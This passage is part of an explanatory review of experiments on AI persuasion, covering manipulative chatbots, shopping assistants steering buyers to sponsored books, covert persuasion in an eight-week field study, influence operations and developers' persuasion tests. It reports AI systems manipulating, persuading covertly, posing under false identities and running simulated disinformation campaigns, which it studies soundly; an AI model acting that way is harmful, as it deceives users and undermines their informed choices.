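| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The instruction to manipulate made cues more than three times as common but changed no outcome by more than about 4 points, and all four differences could be due to chance. Talking to the model at all had a larger effect, raising the share who switched sides by 14 to 18 points compared with the cards.

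Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy, but their results for money and health complicate this. When the model was instructed to manipulate people, 49 percent strengthened their preference for a fund, compared with 42 percent without the instruction. For supplements, 59 percent strengthened their preference, compared with 50 percent, and 55 percent switched, compared with 41 percent. None of these three differences is likely to be due to chance. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge there, so nobody knows how many more cues the model used in the two domains where the instruction clearly changed some outcomes.

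Steering may have had a small effect on policy views as well. The study has twelve comparisons between the two AI groups, four in each domain, and the group with the manipulative model was at least slightly ahead in all of them. Many of these comparisons involve the same people, so they aren't independent. But the six comparisons of beliefs involve different people, and if steering made no difference, that group would be ahead in all six only about one time in 64. For policy, the difference in switching sides is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the effect could still be large enough to matter in a close vote.

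Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the cues, because only one of the two models had instructions not to deceive people. The other may have made more false claims as well as more appeals to fear.

The choice of control mattered here too. In the health experiments, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did (50 percent versus 58 percent). The health cards, which quoted made-up reviews from a focus group, worked unusually well, and participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

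### Techniques that follow the reader

The researchers also looked at individual conversations about policy. People were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or maligned others.

These results are exploratory. The researchers tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to be hard. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases hardly agreed with the judge (an alpha of 0.15), and they agreed with laypeople no better than chance.

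A larger problem is that the model selected when to use each cue. Suppose the library's chatbot talks to 200 residents, half of them receptive and half resistant, and often appeals to fear when it meets resistance. Suppose also that an appeal to fear makes any resident 5 percentage points more likely to be persuaded.

| | Receptive residents who came round | Resistant residents who came round | All who came round |
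|---|---|---|---|
| With an appeal to fear | 13 of 20 (65%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |
| Without one | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Appeals to fear helped in both groups, but overall the residents who saw them were 19 points less likely to be persuaded, because the chatbot had used fear mostly on the people who were hardest to persuade. Someone who looked only at the last column would advise the campaign to drop its most useful technique.

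The same thing may have happened with Gemini's appeals to fear and guilt. People who object also tend to have longer conversations, which give the model more chances to use every cue. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every outcome, so a cue that the model used more often in one country could seem more or less effective than it is.

Researchers can adjust for country and for people's first ratings, but resistance that only shows up during the conversation is much harder to adjust for, because what a person says in the fifth turn may already be a response to a cue in the fourth.

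Resistance also affects propensity, or how often a model produces manipulative cues. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 percent of replies with explicit steering and 22.3 percent without, more than twice the rates with real people. They attributed this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A cue rate therefore depends on the people a model talked to as well as on the model.

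### Selling sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one with a click from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever the system found books for a customer, it randomly made a fifth of them "sponsored", so a customer choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

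| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

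Active persuasion nearly tripled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, compared with the search page. Compared with the neutral assistant, the increase was 34 percentage points, and this comparison is fairer because both groups had a conversation. Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the instruction to persuade caused that increase. All five models had similar effects.

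Labels and a warning lowered the share by less than 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection score is the share of the books a customer named as promoted that were sponsored, and customers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22 percent of people who used the openly persuasive assistant noticed any bias, though most of the books they named were sponsored. Even with labels on the screen, the average score was only 35 percent. Some people in that group may have seen the labels but not thought of a disclosed promotion as bias.

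Customers could then swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so people who had been steered seemed to value their choice as much as the others did. When customers learned which books the shop had promoted, about 5 in 100 of those who had met a persuasive assistant switched to the cash. But this was a low-stakes choice of a free book from a list of popular titles.

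To find out how the assistants persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven strategies, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three models labelled every description, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. The researchers then compared how the assistant treated sponsored books and their rivals within the same conversation. The openly persuasive assistant praised sponsored books extravagantly 96 percentage points more often than it praised rivals that way. It also linked sponsored books to the customer's tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats or warnings to rivals 55 points more often than to sponsored books, and gave rivals perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.

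The praise showed no significant association with what customers chose, while hedging about rivals showed the strongest. Customers were 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about every rival and no sponsored book than when it treated them equally. The corresponding difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for appeals to the customer's tastes. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants persuaded customers more by running down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books.

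The result for praise is weaker than it looks. Almost every conversation contained praise, so its presence can't distinguish the conversations that worked from those that didn't. Praise might account for much of the 34-point increase or none of it.

### Explaining the cost of concealment

The assistant that hid its intentions sold fewer sponsored books, by 20.5 percentage points. To see why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through measured steps and a remainder:

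difference = remainder + sum over strategies of (change in use × association with choice)

Concealment reduced the gap in hedging from 55 points to 38. Hedging has an association of about 21 points with sales, so the change accounts for 0.17 × 21, or roughly 3.6 points of lost sales. The same calculation gives about 6.4 points for flat descriptions, where the gap fell from 42 points to 8, and 3.8 points for appeals to the customer's tastes, where it fell from 65 to 33. The other eight strategies partly offset these losses, and all eleven together account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points.

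Adding measures of language, such as length and confidence of tone, reduced the remainder to 1.7 points, so the measured features accounted for over 90 percent of the difference. Much of this was due to length. The open assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, and the concealed assistant wrote 29 more.

The figure of 90 percent is imprecise, because the p-value of 0.76 for the remainder implies an uncertainty of about 11 points in either direction. The analysis also can't identify which feature was responsible, because strategies and length overlap. When the model included both, the associations for hedging, flat descriptions and personal appeals all fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

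Only one of the two factors in each of the formula's products comes from random assignment. Customers were randomly assigned to assistants, so the instructions caused the change in use. The assistant's hedging in each conversation was not randomized, so the association between hedging and choice has the same weakness as the one for Gemini's appeals to fear, though here the bias could run in the opposite direction.

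Salvi and colleagues warn that features of a conversation could have both led the assistant to use more strategies and made the customer easier to persuade. Suppose a customer asks for a slow historical mystery, and the search returns four thrillers and a sponsored book that fits perfectly. The assistant can truthfully say that the sponsored book suits her tastes and warn that the others are fast-paced. She picks the sponsored book, as she would have done from the covers alone. When the sponsored book is a thriller, the assistant can truthfully say less in its favor, and she is more likely to pick something else. Across many such conversations, hedging and personal appeals would be associated with success even if neither persuaded anyone.

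### Reconciling the results

The studies contrast partly because the Index had to predict individual readers, while the mediation analysis explained a difference between group averages. A large average effect can still give poor individual predictions. Someone who knew only which assistant a customer had met, and guessed "sponsored" for the open one and "not sponsored" for the concealed one, would be right about 60 percent of the time, even though the two groups differ by 20.5 points. For switching sides on policy, where steering made a difference of about 4 points at most, the same kind of guess would be right about 52 percent of the time. An accuracy of 0.533 is about what we should expect if wording has the small effects that O'Keefe and Hoeken found.

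The counts also measure different things. The Persuasion Index scores one text at a time, and DeepMind's judge checked for cues within a reply, while Salvi and colleagues compared how an assistant treated two sets of products. The description "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" contains no rhetorical technique and would score low on most of the Index, but it helps to sell a sponsored book that gets three glowing sentences beside it. Counting the techniques in a single text can't show this effect, or what the text leaves out.

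The choices differed as well. Most people already have views on the police, whereas the shoppers were choosing among five unfamiliar novels, and much of what they read about all five came from the shopping assistant. People are easier to steer when they know little about the options, especially when one source describes them all. This may also be why Gemini did so much better than its cards when people chose between invented funds, though Gemini may simply have explained the funds better in conversation.

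Instructions to persuade or conceal changed how much the shopping assistants wrote and which books they wrote about. The instruction to manipulate seems mainly to have made Gemini add fear, guilt and blame to a case it was already making. If most of the persuasion comes from the case, as the experiments on information density suggest, adding such cues should make little difference, but shortening the case should make a large one. This explanation fits all the results, but nobody set out to test it.

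Salvi and colleagues' shop would be a good place to test this. The system could show every customer the same kind of praise for sponsored books and randomize whether the assistant adds caveats about the rival books. If hedging really has a 21-point effect, about 90 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a 4-point effect, like the difference in how many people switched sides on policy, would take nearly 2,500 in each group.

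## Persuasion in ordinary use

The customers in Salvi and colleagues' shop had come to choose a book, so the assistant had an obvious reason to talk about books. A chatbot asked to plan a trip has no such reason to argue about politics, and people may notice if it does. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which quickly made the news.

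Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose, so they can't measure exposure, meaning how often, if at all, people encounter the persuasive content. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked and measured both exposure and its effect.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

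The researchers built a chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

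The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Told to argue against the person's view of basic income | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

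A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have settled views on it and it relates to everyday subjects like work and money. Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Supporters of a basic income got arguments against it, and opponents got arguments for it. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

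In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had the open conversation, and answered the questions again. By the end of the eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the chatbot's direction (95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the covert chatbot would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to about its 64th.

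The covert effect was statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, which covers only movement in the chatbot's direction. Seven weekly surveys, which included just one of the three questions, showed no clear effect and no sign that one was building up.

The models could argue effectively about basic income. In an earlier test with 1,000 online participants, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

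### Adjusting for exposure

Only 60 percent of the people in the covert group had even one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The other 40 percent could hardly have been persuaded by arguments they never saw, and they pull down the group's average. If the covert instruction had no effect on them, the average is:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on people who met the topic + 0.40 × 0

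Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.057 on the people who encountered the topic, which is still less than a sixth of 0.36. If exposure alone explained the gap, the exposed people would have moved by the full 0.36, and only about 9 percent of the group would have encountered the topic (0.034 / 0.36).

Velez and colleagues registered a stricter version of this calculation, which counted people as exposed only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side, because some of its mentions did not argue that side. Among people who took the final survey, the instruction raised the share who were exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. The interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136, so even its upper end is far below the effect of the open conversation.

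Both calculations assume that the instruction had no effect on unexposed users, which is reasonable but not certain. The chatbot was also instructed to guide conversations gently towards its side, and this may have changed some replies about poverty or automation that never named a basic income. If those replies persuaded anyone in the same direction, the effect of the explicit mentions would be even smaller than 0.057.

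Exposure in real use would probably be lower than 60 percent. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. They estimate that without these changes it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach the same share of people.

### Why the mentions did so little

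In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who met the topic at all did so in nearly four conversations on average, for a total of roughly 200 words over eight weeks. That is close to the open conversation's total, although the open chatbot probably also wrote many sentences of argument that didn't name the policy.

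How the words were spread out may therefore matter more than their number. A participant who wanted help with a budget could skip a sentence about basic income. The open conversation was about basic income, and the chatbot could answer the participant's objections.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions again immediately afterwards, while some people in the covert group had last encountered the topic weeks earlier. Among the 24 percent of participants who had given the chatbot an opening to raise basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert instruction had an effect of 0.099. Adjusting that for exposure gives about 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and recent openings weren't randomly assigned, so it is only a hint that fading explains part of the gap.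 They cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In the experiments with elite debaters, most of AI's effect disappeared within months.

Secrecy seems to be a smaller obstacle than the study's title suggests. In a pilot during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health; for the other half, it gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced account. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost vanished after nine. The topic and comparison group differed from those in the main experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a chatbot evidently can persuade people covertly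 once they are discussing the relevant subject.

More frequent mentions might not have made the chatbot much more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the covert instruction had no larger effect on them. The margin of error for this result is about as large as the whole covert effect, so it is weak evidence.

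The open and covert conditions differed in length, focus, timing and openness, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. To separate openness from focus, researchers could give everyone a full conversation about basic income and randomise only whether the chatbot admits it is trying to persuade.

### Do paid experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This criticism is right when someone takes an effect of 0.36 from a paid conversation and applies it to every chatbot user. A better estimate multiplies the effect of a persuasive conversation by the share of people who have one. Survey experiments can still estimate the effect correctly, even though they don't measure the share.

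The field experiment tested only one issue and one cautious instruction. People's views on familiar issues, such as abortion, are probably harder to change, and a chatbot has fewer chances to change them. Abortion came up in just 0.04 percent of conversations. A determined company could also do more than add an instruction, such as train the model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. Participants were paid to use the chatbot, which probably increased their exposure, but they also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary.

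A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would run a greater risk of losing users. Even with the restrained instruction, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so it isn't clear that they would have left.

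A small effect can still matter when it reaches many people. The researchers treated answers to a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes, counting neutral answers as votes against. Covert persuasion moved 1 percent of votes in the chatbot's direction, compared with 21 percent for the open conversation. Among 10 million users, 1 percent would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. But the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percent, so the true number could be zero or several times larger. The experiment also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a company trying to win a referendum would push everybody the same way.

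An average over all users is also a poor guide to the effect on those who ask for advice. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in September 2026, which found that about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a week, those shares would amount to 510,000 and 10,000 conversations. The researchers point out that people who bring up politics tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot how to vote, since a person with firm views has little reason to ask. The shopping assistants that steered customers towards sponsored books had a similarly receptive audience, because the customers had come for a recommendation.

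Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on ChangeMyView, a forum where users ask strangers to disagree with them. The AI accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98 percent of the forum's real users, partly because they lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The result shows that large effects aren't confined to paid surveys, though ChangeMyView is unusual in that its users seek out opposing arguments.

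Someone who targets particular people can also expose them to persuasive text. A swindler needs only a few victims and can keep contacting the people who reply, so the average shift in opinion among 1,422 chatbot users is almost irrelevant to the risk of fraud.

### From attitudes to behaviour

The field experiment measured attitudes, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do. However, O'Keefe compared 317 studies in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was much the same whether judged by survey answers or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. A campaign that wants residents to attend a council meeting should therefore ask whether they intend to go, as well as whether they support the library.

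O'Keefe's result is about the difference between two messages' effects, which can be the same for attitudes and behaviour even if each message's total effect is not. Suppose that, compared with no leaflet, leaflet A increases support for Sunday opening by 12 percentage points and leaflet B increases it by 8, while A increases the share of residents who sign a petition by 5 points and B increases it by 1. A's effect is 4 points larger than B's on both measures, so a survey about attitudes would correctly identify the better leaflet. But anyone who used A's effect on attitudes to predict its effect on signing would expect an increase of 12 points when the actual increase was 5.

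The petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggest that even the ranking by effect on attitudes may not carry over to actions. The correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies, both results are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, so they don't refute O'Keefe's much larger body of evidence.

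The details suggest a reason for the mismatch between attitudes and petition signing. In the second experiment, an instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. An instruction that combined all the strategies increased it by 23.7. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did. Supporters of Sunday opening may only need someone to show them the petition, not the reasons an opponent would need to change her mind.

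All eight strategies substantially increased signing, so the researchers suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage with it at all. Their participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and signing a petition takes little effort.

### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that chatbots were changing large numbers of votes in the American midterm elections of November 2026. An effect that large might have been noticed by now. A few campaigns used chatbots to talk to voters by text message. In one of these campaigns, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

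Exposure limits how many people a chatbot can persuade. At these rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if the chatbot won over 21 percent of those who replied, as in the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters.

Tadepalli's other electoral evidence is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily. They also did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted, whereas Tadepalli would expect effective AI messages to have produced a late swing towards them. But the Republicans might have lost by even more without the adverts. Polls taken while the adverts were running would also have captured some of their effect, so a party with effective adverts wouldn't necessarily do better than its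 polls predicted. AI-generated adverts also can't answer a viewer's objections as chatbots can, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

Simon (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments, but thinks that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and other researchers that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest, even though a chatbot's words cost almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

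Tadepalli and Simon thus explain the lack of visible effects without disputing the experiments. Linch goes further and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional, largely because its effects in the world seem so limited. That inference partly confuses ability with opportunity, since even a champion debater will persuade nobody if no one will listen.

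The first report on foreign influence operations by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covered five operations. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a campaign that centered on a fake think tank and also seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

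A later operation that used ChatGPT did spread. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

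However, the operation's reach is poor evidence that AI-written text persuades people. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to fake leaked documents, but much of what their front organisation published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI also banned accounts tied to an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. Those articles may have reached readers, but nobody measured whether the readers believed them.

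A lack of evidence counts against an effect only if the effect would probably have produced evidence. Suppose chatbots had shifted half of all voters by 20 percentage points towards one party. The party would have gained 10 points overall, and pollsters, campaigns and journalists would probably have noticed. The lack of such evidence from the midterms makes an effect that large unlikely. But if chatbots had shifted only 5 percent of voters by the same amount, the party would have gained 1 point, which would be impossible to detect when polls are off by 4 points and there is no way to rerun the election without chatbots.

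Evidence about covert operations is also incomplete, because we know about only the ones that somebody caught. OpenAI can look for covert operations only among its own users. A group that runs an openly available model on its own computers has no account for a company to ban, and its operation may never appear in a report.

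## What developers' tests and laws measure

Before a company releases a model, it can't see how the model affects ordinary users, but it can score the model's text, have another model play the reader, or pay people to take part in an experiment. Companies and governments have also written rules about manipulation, most of which depend on effects that scoring the text can't establish.

### OpenAI's persuasion tests

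OpenAI publishes system cards alongside new models to report its safety tests. In 2024, it measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbots affected people's opinions on political topics. The text narrowly crossed the company's preset threshold for medium risk, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes tests of a later model that didn't measure anyone's change of opinion. For one of them, the company collected posts from ChangeMyView and persuasive replies that people had written, then had its models try to persuade the authors of those posts. Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, in 3,000 evaluations. OpenAI turned the scores into a percentile:

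AI percentile = chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

The company's models scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles, and it reserved "superhuman" for scores above the 95th. The percentile measures how often AI replies were rated above human ones, but not by how much. Suppose every AI reply gets a 4, while 85 percent of human replies get a 3 and the rest get a 5. The AI's percentile is 85, and it would still be 85 if the 3s had been 1s.

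The raters were also judging arguments addressed to someone else, so the test measures perceived effectiveness, even though its material comes from a forum where people report real changes of mind. O'Keefe found that such ratings poorly predict which message persuades more. A high percentile is therefore weak evidence that a model would change more minds.

In another test, raters saw two short political posts by different models and chose the more persuasive one. Both posts supported the same side, so raters couldn't choose based on which side they agreed with. A version of o1 without its safety measures won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

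Two further tests replaced the human readers with GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and has instructions to be rational about it. Over 1,000 conversations, o1 got a payment 27 percent of the time with its safety measures and 24 percent without them, but it collected only 4 percent of the available money with them, compared with 5 percent without. The safety measures therefore seem to have made o1 more likely to get a payment but reduced the average amount it collected per successful conversation from about $21 to about $15.

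In MakeMeSay, the model being tested tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. A person can say "crate" without changing their mind, so the task is closer to a test of trickery than of persuasion.

These two were the only persuasion tests left in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57 percent of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, partly because it requested just $2 or $3. It also got GPT-4o to say the codeword 72 percent of the time. GPT-4o is always the target, so the tests can show which models succeed against it more often, but not how those models would do against people, whose reactions models predict poorly.

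OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and how others encounter it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance", which one simulated conversation can't reproduce.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, had listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories in 2023. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That threshold was about effects on people, and neither the ratings nor the simulated con tricks could show whether a model had reached it.

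Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from.

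According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead of the tracking, the company now relies on its rules for how models should behave, restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse.

OpenAI can make a case under the criteria. A campaign that swung an election might not directly injure anyone, and a quick correction can undo a false belief, as it did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. But telling voters after an election that a chatbot misled them would not change the result.

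OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion altogether is less clear. The new framework has a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list and left persuasion off it. Persuasion's failure to meet the criteria can't be the whole reason, since nothing else on the second list meets them either. The company may doubt that persuasion could cause harm on that scale, but it doesn't give an argument for this.

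In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion. The seven-point safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) doesn't mention persuasion either, though a short overview may not list every test.

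### Google's threshold and Anthropic's simulated campaign

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its policy on severe risks that September. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

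Counting manipulative cues can't show that a model has reached this threshold, because the threshold concerns consequences. Google therefore runs tests with people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, according to a company representative that year, Google's new evaluations included human participants. Its study of Gemini 3 Pro used one-sided information cards as a control, which suits the threshold because the cards show what people would do with slanted information but no AI.

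The study still covers only part of what the threshold requires. Google sets no figure for a "substantial" change, so it's unclear whether the manipulative model's 6-point lead over the cards in petition signatures would count, even if it weren't due to chance. Linking the petition results to severe harm would also require estimates of how many people such a model would reach and what they would do next. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change.

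Google also argues that costly security measures aren't justified because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This resembles OpenAI's argument for solutions across society. The two companies may disagree more about whether a slow, uncertain harm should have its own threshold than about how dangerous persuasion is.

Anthropic's 2024 study measured changes in readers' ratings, but a newer test from the company measures a model's ability to run an influence operation. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes this test, which appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The model works on a mock social media platform, where it faces moderation and opposing activity. In one scenario, it runs a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic tested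 a version with less training in avoiding harm, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do.

The platform is simulated, so the test can't show whether the posts would keep anyone from voting. But it does cover the problem of getting content in front of people, which most persuasion experiments skip. A model with mediocre arguments could do well by avoiding the moderators, and in the real world that might matter more than the arguments.

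### Willingness and ability

Even a highly persuasive model is of no use to a propagandist if it refuses to help. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) tested whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, not whether they succeed. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, the tested model talks to a simulated user about conspiracy theories, controversial issues or plainly harmful subjects such as radicalisation. Another model then judges whether the tested model tried to persuade the user. Many models were frequently willing to try, and jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, could make them more willing.

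This test needs no human readers because an attempt to persuade is visible in the transcript. If a model writes, "You should join the group tonight, and here is why", that is an attempt to recruit the user, even if the user is another model. The message's effect would depend on what the reader already believes, how much they trust the chatbot and what else they have heard about the group. The transcript doesn't contain this information, so researchers need human readers to measure the effect.

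A model's average effect depends on both its willingness and its ability:

average shift per request = share of requests with an attempt × average shift per attempt

Suppose model A agrees to persuade in 10 percent of cases and moves people by 10 points when it does, while model B agrees in 90 percent of cases but moves people by only 1 point. Averaged over all cases, A moves people by 1 point and B by 0.9 points. A test of attempts would rate B as much riskier, while a test of ability would rate A that way. If a model reliably refuses, its ability matters much less, because that ability is multiplied by an attempt rate close to zero.

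Researchers therefore need different versions of a model to measure willingness and ability. They should leave the safeguards on when measuring willingness, since the safeguards are what they are testing, but use a version that rarely refuses when measuring ability. OpenAI left the finished version of o1 out of its comparison of political posts because the model refused to write them. If the company had counted each refusal as a loss, o1 would have scored low because of its refusals rather than its ability to persuade.

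Tests of a model's willingness to persuade still need people. Researchers need human labels to check the model judge, and a simulated user may provoke the model in ways that a real user wouldn't, as seems to have happened with Gemini 3 Pro. The Attempt to Persuade Eval can therefore show that a model is willing to promote a harmful cause, but how often the model does so may differ in ordinary use.

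### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban applies only when there is a manipulative technique, a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. For example, a lender's chatbot might tell customers who are late with the rent that they will lose their homes within days unless they borrow now. The ban would cover this only if all three conditions were met.

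The system must use either subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A style score could support this part of the case. A judge could count how often the chatbot threatens customers with eviction, and a fact-checker could establish that tenants really have months to pay. The count can't show by itself that the technique is purposeful. It would be better evidence of purpose if the threats appeared mainly when customers hesitated, or if the lender's instructions asked for them.

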